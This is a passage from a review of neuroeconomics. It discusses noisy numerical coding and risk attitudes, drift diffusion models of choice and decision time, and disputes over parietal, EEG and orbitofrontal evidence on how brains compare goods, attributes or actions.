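Stimulating the region tests causation more directly, but the results conflict. *Risk preferences causally rely on parietal magnitude representations* reports that magnetic pulses over the right parietal cortex of 35 people weakened the number-tuned responses and made choices noisier. The pulses also made people more risk seeking, whereas the basic model predicts the opposite, since noisier coding of both amounts lowers β. The researchers explain the result with a model in which the pulses added noise mainly to small amounts, so that people overestimated them. An earlier study, *Reduced Risk-Taking following Disruption of the Intraparietal Sulcus* (Coutlee, Kiyonaga and colleagues, 2016), found less risk taking after disrupting the same fold of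 cortex. A model that lets the noise affect different amounts could fit both findings, so neither is a strong test unless researchers predict in advance which amounts the noise will affect.

### Lottery anomalies without risk

If people misjudge gambles because they process the numbers imprecisely, they should make similar mistakes when nothing is uncertain. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this with "mirrors". The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 is 10% of $25 for certain, or $2.50, described in the same format as the lottery. People valued mirrors and lotteries almost identically. They overvalued mirrors with small percentages as if weighting probabilities, and showed apparent loss aversion even when they could not lose anything. People with stronger anomalies for mirrors also had stronger anomalies for lotteries.

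Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour prospect theory describes reflects the difficulty of combining the parts of an option into one value. Noisy number coding could be one source of that difficulty, but his argument does not depend on it. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, points out that the paper does not discuss how complexity would lead to the same predictions as prospect theory.

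The main dispute is whether participants understood the task. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that the match between mirrors and lotteries came from the 75% of participants who made errors on the comprehension questions. These participants also chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. In his initial reply (2025), Oprea accepted that the pattern seemed to disappear at the median among people who made no errors, but showed that it remained at the mean. He argued that the median summarises these data poorly.

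But careless answers can distort a mean. Suppose three quarters of people value the mirror of 10% of $25 correctly, at $2.50, and the rest pick a number at random between $0 and $25. The median is $2.50 but the mean is $5. For 90% of $25, the median is $22.50 but the mean is $20. The means follow the familiar pattern of overweighting small percentages and underweighting large ones, even though no one in the example does either. A mean is therefore weak evidence of a shared bias unless researchers can rule out random answers.

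### Observations that would separate the accounts

All of these accounts can explain why someone is indifferent between a sure $10 and a 58% chance of $19.76. Curved utility does so with u(x) = x^0.8, and probability weighting by giving the 58% chance a weight of 51%. They differ when the person receives 58% of the prize for certain, or when number coding becomes noisier:

| Account | Prize that matches $10, at a 58% chance | Prize that matches $10, at 58% of it for sure | Effect of noisier number coding |
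|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy coding | $19.76 | $19.76 | Prize must be larger |
| Curved utility of gains | $19.76 | $17.24 | None |
| Probability weighting | $19.76 | $17.24 | None |
| Complexity | $19.76 | $19.76 | Depends on whether the choice gets harder |

Mirrors would thus separate the two processing errors from the two kinds of preference, provided that participants understand them. To separate noisy number coding from complexity in general, an experimenter could vary the number of steps in the calculation while keeping the amounts equally easy to perceive. The bias should grow with the number of steps if complexity is the cause, and vary with each person's precision in a task such as judging clouds of coins if number coding is the cause.

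The basic noisy coding model predicts too much risk aversion when people have a small chance of a large gain. With β = 0.8, a 10% chance of a prize would match a sure $10 only if the prize were about $178, but people often accept much less favourable gambles of this kind. Khaw and colleagues therefore add noise to the coding of probabilities too, so that estimates of the odds also shrink towards a prior. This produces an inverse-S weighting curve like the one in prospect theory.

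The two explanations of the curve still make different predictions, because a curve that comes from a prior should change when the prior does. In *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, Frydman and Jin report that people's valuations of lotteries are more sensitive to probabilities they expect to encounter more often, which a fixed weighting function would not predict.

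## From value to choice: accumulating evidence to a bound

The rules so far give the probability of each choice but not how long the choice takes. People usually need more time when two options are close in value, and they make more mistakes when they hurry. The drift diffusion model explains both patterns by assuming that noisy evidence accumulates during a decision until it reaches one of two bounds. Psychologists first applied it to memory and perception, and neuroeconomists now apply it to choices between goods.

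### One process for choices and times

Let X be the evidence so far for the better of two options. It starts at zero and grows by an average of v per second, a rate known as the drift. Noise also moves it up and down at random, with a standard deviation of s over one second. The chooser takes the better option if X reaches a, and the worse one if X reaches −a first. The model then implies that

P(better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va/s²))

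mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

When v is 0.5 and a and s are both 1, the quantity behind the first formula, e^(−2vX/s²), simplifies to e^(−X). Its average stays constant as evidence accumulates, because the drift lowers the average exactly as much as the noise raises it. The quantity starts at 1 and ends at e^(−1), or 0.37, if the chooser takes the better option, and at e, or 2.72, otherwise. So 0.37P + 2.72(1 − P) must equal 1, which makes P 73%. The second formula follows from the first. The evidence ends at 1 on 73% of trials and at −1 on the other 27%, so it ends at 0.46 on average. Because the evidence drifts at 0.5 per second, the average decision takes 0.92 seconds.

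If the drift doubles to 1, the chooser takes the better option 88% of the time and decides in 0.76 seconds on average. If the bound doubles instead, the chooser is right just as often but takes 3.05 seconds on average. A person with a strong preference and a person who is careful can therefore choose the better option equally often, and can be told apart only by their decision times.

### From accumulated evidence to random utility

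To apply the model to goods, researchers usually assume that the drift is proportional to the difference in value, v = d × (V(A) − V(B)). The first formula then becomes the logit rule, with a noise level of s²/(2da). If d is 0.5 and a and s are 1, the noise level is 1. Someone who values an apple at 3 and an orange at 2 will choose the apple 73% of the time and take 0.92 seconds on average to decide.

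The logit rule treats the noise level as a fixed number, whereas in the accumulation model it depends on how much evidence the chooser demands. Doubling the bound halves the noise level. Decision times still carry information about value when choices no longer do. With the same parameters, options that differ by 10 and options that differ by 20 both lead to the better choice more than 99.9% of the time, but the decision takes 0.2 seconds in the first case and 0.1 in the second. *Measuring utility with diffusion models* (Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of information to estimate utilities, drift rates and bounds directly from experimental data, without asking people to rate the options or assuming a particular shape for the utility function. The estimates still depend on the assumption that the drift reflects a difference in value.

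In *The (Neural) Dynamics of Stochastic Choice* (2019), Webb extends the link to accumulation models in general, deriving from them a random utility model in which the distribution of the random part depends on response time. Economists who ignore this dependence can get people's preferences wrong. Suppose a shopper uses a bound of 1 for snacks and 2 for phones, and the drift is 0.5 in both cases. She takes the better snack 73% of the time and the better phone 88% of the time. An economist who assumes equal noise will conclude that the phones differ twice as much in value as the snacks. Webb suggests reducing such biases by adding response times or neural measurements to the estimation, and works through examples with risk and brand preferences.

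### Do quick choices and slow choices differ?

When the bounds are constant, the evidence at the moment of choice is a or −a however long the decision took, so the model predicts that quick and slow choices between a given pair of options are equally accurate. In practice, quick choices are more often correct. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, explain this with a chooser who does not know the utility of either option and loses a constant amount of utility for each second spent gathering information. If the evidence is still near zero after a long time, the options are probably about equally good, so further thought is not worth the time. The chooser should therefore settle for less evidence as time passes.

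Moving bounds make the drift diffusion model more flexible, but it still cannot fit every dataset. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*. They give a condition on choice probabilities that holds only if some drift diffusion model could have produced the data, and they base a statistical test on it.

The accuracy of choices at each decision time gives the shape of the bound. If the bounds are symmetric and have height a(t) at time t, the log odds of a correct choice made at that time are 2va(t)/s². Suppose 73% of the choices made after one second are correct, and 62% of those made after two. The log odds are about 1 and 0.5, so the bound has fallen by half. Once the shape is known, the average decision time fixes the drift. With nothing left to adjust, the model predicts the whole distribution of decision times, which the researcher can compare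 with the observed one.

However, accuracy can fall with response time even when the bounds are constant. If the drift varies from trial to trial, perhaps because a person's appetite or attention varies, the trials with a weak drift will be both slower and less accurate.

### Ramps and steps in the parietal cortex

Most neural evidence for accumulation comes from monkeys that judge motion, because experimenters can directly set the strength of the motion. The monkey watches a cloud of dots. Some move together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and the monkey reports the direction by looking at a target on that side. Researchers record from neurons in the parietal area LIP whose response field covers one of the targets.

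Averaged over many trials, the firing rates of these neurons follow the model closely. They start to depend on the motion about 200 milliseconds after it begins, and they climb faster when it is stronger. About 100 milliseconds before the monkey looks at the target in the response field, they reach the same level whether the motion was strong or weak, as expected if the decision ends at a bound.

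But the average firing rate can climb steadily even when the rate on each trial does not. Suppose a cell jumps from 10 to 30 spikes per second, and the jump comes after 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700 milliseconds on five different trials. The average rate over these trials rises from 10 to 14, 18, 22, 26 and then 30, which looks like a ramp.

In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) tested this possibility on 40 LIP neurons whose average responses ramped. They fitted two models to each cell's spikes: a ramping model, in which the underlying firing rate drifted and diffused towards an upper bound, and a stepping model, in which it jumped once, up or down, at a random time. A score that penalises complexity favoured the stepping model for 31 of the 40 cells. The evidence was strong for stepping in 25 cells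 and for ramping in 6. The stepping model also reproduced how the variance of the responses changed over time, whereas the ramping model's predictions were badly wrong. Although the team fitted the models without using the monkeys' choices, the direction of the inferred step predicted those choices better than spike counts did.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"*, objected that this conclusion depended on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence, and that the stepping model explained existing data less well than accumulation models did. Latimer and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that if different cells step at different times on the same trial, the population as a whole can still ramp, and that only simultaneous recordings can show whether it does.

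Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, made such recordings, using probes with many contacts to record between 54 and 203 LIP neurons at once in eight sessions with two monkeys. They reduced the activity on each trial to a weighted sum across the neurons and chose the weights in several ways. One method chose the weights that best produced a straight ramp. Another used the pattern that explained the most variance in the activity, with no hypothesis about decisions. A third averaged the neurons whose response fields covered the target on the opposite side from the recording. All three methods gave similar signals.

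On single trials these signals wandered and drifted apart from one another, with statistics close to those of diffusion. In pure diffusion, the variance grows in proportion to time, and the correlation between the evidence at two times is the square root of the ratio of the earlier time to the later one. The evidence after 100 milliseconds should therefore have a correlation of 0.5 with the evidence after 400. After allowing for smoothing and for variance from other sources, Steinemann and colleagues found correlations very similar to the theoretical ones. The variance also grew, but more slowly at later times, as it would with a bound.

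A signal with the right statistics might still be unrelated to the decision, so the team compared it with behaviour. Among decisions that took at least 670 milliseconds, a higher signal in the first 550 milliseconds was associated with more frequent and faster choices of the corresponding target, even when the motion was equally strong. This relationship strengthened over time. Once the team accounted for the signal at 550 milliseconds, its earlier values added much less information about behaviour, as expected if the signal is a running total that already contains the earlier evidence. Signals computed with randomly chosen weights had almost no relationship with behaviour.

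These results make it hard to maintain that the population's activity steps. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, compare the neurons to a flock of birds, in which each bird may follow its own path while the flock turns smoothly. The activity of individual LIP cells may still differ from their sum, but Talluri and Nienborg doubt that this would matter for behaviour.

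Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision in the parietal cortex*, reanalysed the same recordings and found that firing reaches a common level before a choice only on average. Just before the eye movement, some cells fired more after strong motion, and others fired more after long decisions. These differences predicted fairly well whether the monkey had chosen correctly. The drift diffusion model cannot represent this information, because its accumulated evidence reaches the same level at the end of every decision. The model's X therefore corresponds to a weighted sum of LIP cells' activity, and the cells also carry information that X lacks.

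In these experiments, the monkey uses the same eye movement to report both when it has decided and what it has decided, so the neural signals for the two are hard to separate. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* separates them by having monkeys first look at a neutral target to show that they have finished deciding, then report the direction of motion with a second eye movement.

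### Silencing the ramp

A signal that tracks accumulated evidence and predicts choice could still be a copy of a computation done elsewhere. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared LIP with the middle temporal area (MT), a visual region whose cells respond to motion. On trials with identical motion, they measured how well each cell's firing predicted the monkey's choice, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT.

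They then used a drug to silence neurons in each area. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not a significant change, and did not make the monkeys favour either side. The drug had clearly worked in LIP, because in another task, where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often. So although LIP's activity was more closely related to the choice than MT's, the monkeys could do the motion task without LIP.

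Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, proposed that the rest of the brain had made up for the loss. They mapped the part of LIP that contains the relevant neurons, then silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz's team had. They used four monkeys and two tasks, one with moving dots and one in which the monkeys judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first hundred trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. In most sessions this bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone after 500, although the neurons stayed silent. The bias also shrank from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received the drug, but not in the fourth, whose neurons the researchers silenced genetically.

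An experiment that averages over a long session could therefore miss a real effect. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of compensation within and across their sessions and found none, so any compensation must have been too fast for them to detect. Jeurissen and colleagues think the neurons still working around the smaller silenced area could have allowed such fast compensation. They also suggest that the dot display in the earlier study gave the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence over time.

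Even the larger experiment does not show that LIP accumulates evidence. In the drift diffusion model, losing part of the accumulation should make choices less sensitive to the strength of the evidence, while a starting point nearer one bound biases choices toward that option. Silencing LIP mainly biased the monkeys' choices, and its effects on sensitivity were inconsistent. Jeurissen and colleagues answer that silencing LIP on one side should mostly cause a bias anyway, because the intact LIP on the other side still carries evidence for both options. That is reasonable, but it means the results fit both an area that accumulates evidence and one that only favours one side.

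Better evidence suggests that the bound depends on a mechanism downstream of LIP, so a researcher who looked for the whole model in one area would miss part of it. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to control eye movements, receives signals from LIP. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, silencing the colliculus prolonged the build-up of activity in LIP and raised LIP's average firing rate from 20.6 to 26.4 spikes per second just before a decision ended. LIP activity therefore had to climb higher before the monkey acted.

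### Looking at one option and then the other

Moving dots supply a stream of noisy evidence, but a picture of a snack does not change while someone looks at it. Where would the evidence come from when a person chooses between two snacks? Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, propose that it depends partly on where the person looks. In their model, the evidence drifts towards the left-hand snack at one of two rates:

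looking left: drift = d × (V(left) − θ × V(right))

looking right: drift = d × (θ × V(left) − V(right))

Here θ is a weight between 0 and 1 that discounts the snack the person is not looking at. If θ is 1, gaze has no effect and the model reduces to the ordinary one. If θ is 0, only the snack in view counts.

Thirty-nine people rated 70 foods and then chose between pairs of them while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers fitted the model to half of the choices and tested it on the other half. The best value of θ for the whole group was 0.3, and both 0 and 1 fitted significantly worse. When they fitted each person separately, θ averaged 0.52 and varied widely between people.

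Suppose the left snack is worth 5, the right one 8, and θ is 0.3. While the person looks left, the evidence moves towards the left snack at a rate of 5 − 2.4 = 2.6, in units of d. While they look right, it moves towards the right snack at 8 − 1.5 = 6.5. If they look at both for equal time, the average drift clearly favours the better snack, but it favours the worse one if they spend more than about 71% of the time looking at it. Krajbich and colleagues found corresponding biases towards the snack people had looked at last, unless it was much worse, and towards the one they had looked at for longer, even after allowing for the ratings.

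In this experiment, the first look went to the better snack only about half the time, and the length of later looks did not depend significantly on the rating of the snack in view. There was therefore little sign that people looked longer at a snack because they already preferred it. With three snacks on the screen, however, Gluth and colleagues found that people lost interest in poor options sooner, so value can also direct gaze. The strongest evidence that gaze affects choice comes from experiments that control how long people see each option. They find that seeing an option for longer makes people more likely to choose it.

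The model needs a value scale with a true zero, which utility lacks, because θ multiplies the value itself and adding a constant to every value changes the predictions. The logit rule depends only on differences in value. The model also predicts that people decide faster between two good snacks than between two poor ones. If both snacks are worth V, the drift while looking at either is 0.7V toward that snack, so higher values move the evidence faster and it reaches a bound sooner.

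Brain scans give some support for the weighting. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports that gaze amplified signals of accumulated value in the pre-supplementary motor area, a midline region that helps prepare actions, and to some extent in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

### Is the human signal an artefact?

BOLD signals are too slow to show evidence building up within a second, so researchers have turned to EEG to look for it in people. The main candidate signal is the centroparietal positivity, a positive voltage over the top and back of the head that grows during a decision and peaks around the response.

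Pisauro, Fouragnan and colleagues (2017), in *Neural correlates of evidence accumulation during value-based decisions revealed via simultaneous EEG-fMRI*, reported such a build-up in 21 hungry people who had 1.25 seconds to choose between two snacks. The voltage rose more slowly before slow choices but reached about the same level at the response. The build-up disappeared when people only looked at the same snack pictures. Using fMRI scans taken during the task, the team traced the signal to the posterior medial frontal cortex, an area on the midline that also helps control movement.

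Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals*, gave people up to four seconds to choose between consumer goods. As usual, people chose faster when the goods differed more in value and also when both were better, as the gaze model predicts. But the voltage did not behave like accumulated evidence. It peaked more than half a second before the response. If evidence rises more slowly to the same bound in slow decisions, the voltage shortly before the response should be higher on slow trials, but it was higher on fast ones. A second group of 39 people also showed higher voltage on fast trials.

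Frömer and colleagues attribute the earlier findings to how researchers average EEG. Suppose every trial contains the same brief bump in voltage 400 milliseconds after the pictures appear, and nothing accumulates. The bump comes 300 milliseconds before the response if a person responds after 700 milliseconds, and 600 milliseconds before it if they respond after 1,000. When a researcher lines up the trials by response and averages them, the bumps smear into a slope like the one accumulation would produce. The slope is steep for fast trials, where the bumps fall close to the response and to one another, and shallow for slow ones.

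To remove the overlap, they fitted a model in which the voltage is the sum of one response to the pictures and another to the button press. They applied it to four earlier datasets, one of snack choices from Pisauro and colleagues and three of perceptual decisions. In all four, a standard analysis found the signs of accumulation before the response, and the correction removed them.

O'Connell, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing away common neural choice signals does not make them artifacts*, showed that this last step is weaker evidence than it seems. The correction assumes that each part of the voltage has a fixed timing relative to either the pictures or the button press. An accumulation signal doesn't, because it ramps up between the two events, over a longer time when the decision is slow and a shorter time when it is fast. O'Connell's team simulated a signal consisting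 only of such a ramp and applied the same correction. The method assigned the beginning of the ramp to the pictures and the end to the response, and the true difference between fast and slow trials mostly vanished. Frömer and colleagues had argued from their own simulations that a real accumulation signal would remain detectable somewhere in the two parts. O'Connell and colleagues reply that splitting the signal leaves each part too weak for the statistical tests to detect.

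Simulations by Frömer's team thus show that the average can ramp up without accumulation, and simulations by O'Connell's team show that the ramp can disappear after correction even when accumulation occurs. For perceptual decisions, other findings favour accumulation. For example, small changes in the strength of the evidence during a decision alter how the voltage builds up, and these alterations predict the response.

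The two sides largely agree about choices based on preference. O'Connell and colleagues accept, based on the slow choices, that the centroparietal signal does not trace the comparison of values that ends in an action. They suggest that it may trace recognition of the pictures, which has to come first. Pisauro and colleagues used this signal to find their region in the frontal cortex, so activity there may also reflect recognition, or some other reaction to the pictures, and not the accumulation of value. Their passive-viewing test makes a purely automatic reaction unlikely, but it does not rule out recognition, because people also have less reason to identify the snacks when they have no choice to make.

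## Where options are compared: goods, attributes or actions

The drift diffusion model has two bounds, but its mathematics does not specify what they stand for. If a monkey is choosing between apple juice on the left and grape juice on the right, the bounds could stand for the two juices or for two eye movements. Many experiments cannot separate these possibilities, because on any one trial taking the apple juice means looking left. Some researchers think that the brain compares the options' features one at a time, rather than comparing whole goods or movements.

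### Three architectures

In the good-based model, which Camillo Padoa-Schioppa set out in 2011, the brain gives each good a value that doesn't depend on where it appears, compares the values, and only then plans a movement to obtain the winning good. He proposes that the OFC cells whose firing varies with offer value, chosen value and chosen juice make up this circuit. The model predicts that some neurons will signal the chosen good before the animal can know which movement will obtain it.

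In action-based models, possible movements compete directly, and the plan for a movement is stronger if the movement leads to something valuable. Early evidence came in 1999, when Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher found that LIP neurons fire more before an eye movement that is likely to bring a reward or that brings a large one. In 2007 Paul Cisek proposed more generally that the brain prepares several actions at once and chooses among them during preparation. These models predict that areas controlling movement carry value signals tied to particular movements. Cisek later suggested that options compete both as goods and as actions, and that the relative weight of each depends on the type of choice.

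A third family of models does not assign each option a single value. In some, the chooser compares options one attribute at a time, such as price with price and quality with quality. In others, the chooser attends to one offer at a time and accepts or rejects it, as Benjamin Hayden and Rubén Moreno-Bote proposed in 2018. *Correlates of decisional dynamics in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* describes how a single pool of neurons could do this. The first option becomes a default, which changes how the same cells respond to the next one. These models predict neural signals that depend on what the chooser is attending to.

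All three architectures can implement the same decision rule. Suppose that the value of a drink is a weighted sum of its sweetness s and its probability p, so V = w₁s + w₂p. Then

V(A) − V(B) = w₁(s_A − s_B) + w₂(p_A − p_B)

When value is a weighted sum of attributes, a chooser can work out the value of each good and compare the two totals, or compare the goods on each attribute, such as sweetness or probability, and add up the weighted differences. Both methods give the same answer. If both weights are 1, A has levels 4 and 2, and B has levels 1 and 3, the values are 6 and 4, a difference of 2. The attribute differences are 3 and −1, which also add up to 2. If value is amount times probability, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the two methods still agree. Comparing actions also leads to the same choice if each movement is assigned the value of the good it obtains. Researchers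 can therefore use choices to tell whether the brain compares goods, attributes or actions only through side effects, such as the errors that people and animals make, so most of the evidence comes from recordings and from experiments that disturb the brain.

### How a circuit picks a winner

Every architecture needs a mechanism that turns two graded signals into one choice. The usual proposal is mutual inhibition, in which the cells that favour each option suppress the cells that favour the other. A minimal version is

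τ × (rate of change of r_A) = −r_A + max(0, I_A − w × r_B)

with a matching equation for B. Here r_A is the firing rate of the cells that favour A, I_A is their input, which rises with the value of A, w is the strength of the inhibition, and τ sets the speed. Let the inputs be 10 for A and 8 for B. If w is 0.5, the rates settle at 8 and 4, so both groups stay active and the circuit has not chosen. If w is 2, a small lead for A suppresses B, which frees A from inhibition and widens the lead. The rates end at 10 and 0. With τ at 100 milliseconds and both rates starting at zero, inhibition from A cancels B's input after about 80 milliseconds, and B's rate then decays towards zero.

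When w is 2, the circuit could also settle with B at 8 and A at 0. Noise early in the trial can push it to that state, more easily when the inputs are close. A circuit like this therefore produces the pattern of errors that random utility models describe.

In the cortex, excitatory cells cannot also inhibit other cells, so suppression has to pass through separate inhibitory cells. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) studied how a network might come to route suppression this way without the solution being built in. They built artificial networks of 256 units, 80% excitatory and 20% inhibitory, and used rewards to train them on five choice tasks. The tasks included choices between two goods in different amounts, choices with uncertain outcomes, and choices between goods that appeared one after the other. All 20 networks learned to pick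 the most valuable offer on more than 90% of trials.

Valuation took place in the connections leading into the network, which stored the relative values of the goods, and comparison took place in the connections within it. In 50 further networks, the team varied the value of one good, and the strength of the incoming connections explained 84% of the variance in the relative value inferred from the choices. When the team deleted the connections within the network, the remaining activity still carried information about value, but the network could no longer choose. In the intact network, excitatory units that favoured one good drove inhibitory units that favoured the same good, and these suppressed the excitatory units that favoured the other.

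Units resembling the three groups of OFC cells appeared in every network. Every network also had units that fired less for higher values. All the inputs were excitatory, but inhibition within the network reversed these units' responses. Silencing them made the choices less accurate, which may explain why OFC contains so many cells whose firing falls as value rises.

Battista and colleagues' model shows that a plausible circuit can compare goods, but it cannot show that the brain does so, because they gave the network one output for each good. Kuwabara and colleagues point out that models of this type work equally well if the outputs stand for left and right. The networks also settled on an option well before the signal to respond, and their response times did not depend on how hard the choice was. The networks therefore do little to explain the decision times that accumulation models account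 for.

### Comparing sweetness with sweetness

Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, tested whether OFC neurons compare whole options or single attributes. Two monkeys chose between drinks that varied in sweetness and probability of delivery. Each drink appeared as two bars, one for sweetness and one for probability, each with five levels. A bar's colour indicated whether taller was better or worse.

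The reversed colours provided a behavioural test. A monkey that combines the two bars of each drink into a value should do worse when those bars follow different colour rules, whereas one that compares sweetness with sweetness should do worse when the two sweetness bars follow different rules. On trials where one drink was better in both respects, both monkeys were less accurate when the bars for the same attribute followed different rules, but a difference within a drink had no effect. Their gaze also moved more often between bars for the same attribute than between the two bars of one drink. A weighted sum of sweetness and probability fitted their choices better than a product did.

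The researchers recorded 322 OFC neurons. At any given time, only about 10% varied with both attributes of the chosen drink in the same direction, as a signal of its overall value should. Between 20% and 30% varied with just one attribute. The team then related each cell's firing to where the monkey was looking:

rate = b₀ + b₁ × (attribute in view) + b₂ × (same attribute of the other drink) + b₃ × (other attribute of the same drink) + b₄ × (remaining attribute)

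A cell that adds up the value of the drink in view should have b₁ and b₃ with the same sign, while one that compares like attributes should have b₁ and b₂ with opposite signs. Across the cells, b₁ and b₃ were unrelated, but b₁ and b₂ were negatively correlated, at −0.47 when the monkey looked at a sweetness bar and −0.86 when it looked at a probability bar. The signs swapped about 200 milliseconds after the gaze moved to the matching bar. Fewer than 1.5% of simulated cells that ignored gaze showed such an effect, so it is unlikely to result from the monkeys' habit of looking at better bars first.

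These results favour the attribute-based architecture, but at most 10% of the cells at any moment varied significantly with an attribute defined by gaze. The negative sign could also come from divisive normalization, in which a large value elsewhere lowers a cell's response whether or not any comparison takes place. Perkins and Rich note this possibility, and add that a circuit with fixed mutual inhibition could not easily produce their result, because its cells would have to change which other cells they inhibit every time the eyes moved.

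In other tasks, OFC cells appear to combine attributes. When Pastor-Bernier and colleagues offered bundles of two juices, the activity of some cells followed the value of the whole bundle, while other cells coded each juice separately. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) reports that when monkeys saw two pictures in turn, each standing for a value, the activity of many cells varied with the difference in value when the second picture appeared. Perkins and Rich suggest that some value-difference signals in experiments with sequential offers actually reflect differences between attributes, which correlate with differences in overall value.

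The tasks may also lead subjects to use different strategies. Separate bars for sweetness and probability make it easy to compare options one attribute at a time, which leads to the same choice as comparing total values when value is a weighted sum of the attributes. Subjects can't compare attributes this way when each option is a picture that stands for a single value. Recording the same cells during both kinds of task would show whether OFC switches between strategies or the laboratories sampled different cells.

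### When movements carry a cost

Action-based models look most plausible when one movement takes more effort than another, because the effort belongs to the movement itself. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa tested this case in two brain regions of the same two monkeys (*Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*, 2019; *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices*, 2021). The colour of each offer showed the type of juice, the number of symbols showed the amount, and their shape showed whether obtaining it would take a short or a long eye movement. The offers disappeared after a second, and the targets for the eye movement appeared a second after that, so a monkey knew how much effort each option required before it knew where it would have to look.

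The monkeys slightly preferred short movements. If one unit of juice A is worth ρ units of juice B, an offer of q_A units of A has a value of ρ × q_A. A short movement adds a bonus ξ to the value of either juice. The median bonus was 0.27 units of juice B for one monkey and 0.18 for the other. With ρ = 2 and ξ = 0.27, a monkey would take two units of B with a short movement over one unit of A with a long one, because 2.27 exceeds 2.

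In the orbitofrontal cortex, the firing of some cells varied with the value of an offer, which combined the juice, its amount and the cost of the movement. Other cells signalled the outcome of the choice before the targets appeared. These findings favour the good-based model, because the monkeys had evidently chosen a good before they could plan a movement.

Cai and Padoa-Schioppa found no cells that encoded offer values in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a midline region that earlier studies had linked to effort. This held whether they defined the values by juice, cost, side of the offer or side of the target. Of the 688 cells there, 249 changed their activity with some feature of the task, and this activity varied with the results of the choice, including the chosen value, the chosen cost and the direction of the movement. Just before the juice arrived, 22% of OFC cells signalled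 which juice the monkey had chosen, compared with 2% of cingulate cells. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa conclude that, contrary to what many researchers had expected, the cingulate region does not guide the choice, but may send the motor system information about the expected reward and effort.

Another laboratory had found cingulate signals for the value of movements towards the opposite side. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa argue that those signals may have reflected the direction of the movement, which correlates with its value and was missing from the earlier analysis. Lesion studies give some support to this view. Monkeys with damage to this region still traded reward against effort normally. Rats with similar damage chose the larger reward but were more likely than other rats to give up when they reached the ramp they had to climb.

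The supplementary eye field, a frontal area that helps control eye movements, shows a similar order of events. In *Sequential selection of economic good and action in medial frontal cortex*, Chen and Stuphorn (2015) recorded from cells there while monkeys chose between gambles. The cells signalled the chosen gamble about 100 milliseconds before they signalled the eye movement that would obtain it.

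Hiding the targets until late, however, prevents the monkey from comparing movements early on. The OFC experiment therefore shows that monkeys can choose between goods without a plan of action, but not that they do so when they can see from the start which way to reach. A longer eye movement also takes very little extra effort, and climbing or lifting might involve the motor system more.

### Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex

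Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory tested whether choices depend on the value signals in OFC by passing electric current through the region in two monkeys as they chose between two juices. The offers appeared one after the other at the centre of the screen, and the current flowed during either the first or the second.

In experiments that the team published in 2020, the currents were 25, 50 or 125 microamperes. If moderate current adds spikes to all the offer value cells, range adaptation implies that it should push choices towards the juice with the wider range. In the earlier example, with up to 2 drops of A and 10 drops of B on offer, a drop of A adds 10 spikes per second and a drop of B adds 2, so two extra spikes per second are equivalent to 0.2 drops of A or a whole drop of B. The current did push choices towards the juice with the wider range, most strongly at 50 microamperes. This is good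 evidence that the choices depended on the offer value signals, since a general disturbance would not be expected to favour that juice.

At 125 microamperes the choices also became more random, but only when the current flowed during the second offer, which was the monkey's first chance to compare the two. This might mean that OFC compares the values, but strong current can also affect nerve fibres that pass through OFC and connect other areas.

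Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, repeated the experiment at 5 to 15 microamperes, a current that should stay within OFC. They ran 49 sessions with current during the first offer and 42 with current during the second, stimulating on half of the trials. Current during the second offer made choices more random, with a significantly shallower choice curve in both monkeys, but did not shift the relative value of the juices. Current during the first offer did not make choices more random. For example, if one drop of A is worth two of B and the steepness η falls from 4 to 2, the monkey takes four drops of B over one drop of A on 80% of trials instead of 94%, but its indifference point remains at two drops.

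The current did not change error rates or response times, so the monkeys were probably not just distracted. It also did not make them repeat earlier choices or favour one side. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that OFC takes part in the comparison itself. This supports the good-based model, because OFC in monkeys carries almost no information about movements. They accept that other areas, including motor ones, may contribute too, as in Cisek's later account.

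The effect of the current did not grow steadily with its strength, which weakens the argument. Choices became more random at 5 to 15 microamperes and at 125, but not at 25 or 50. The researchers speculate that very weak current mostly excites inhibitory cells and upsets the balance that mutual inhibition needs, while moderate current excites both types of cell. They did not record the cells' responses to the current, so this explanation has not been tested directly.

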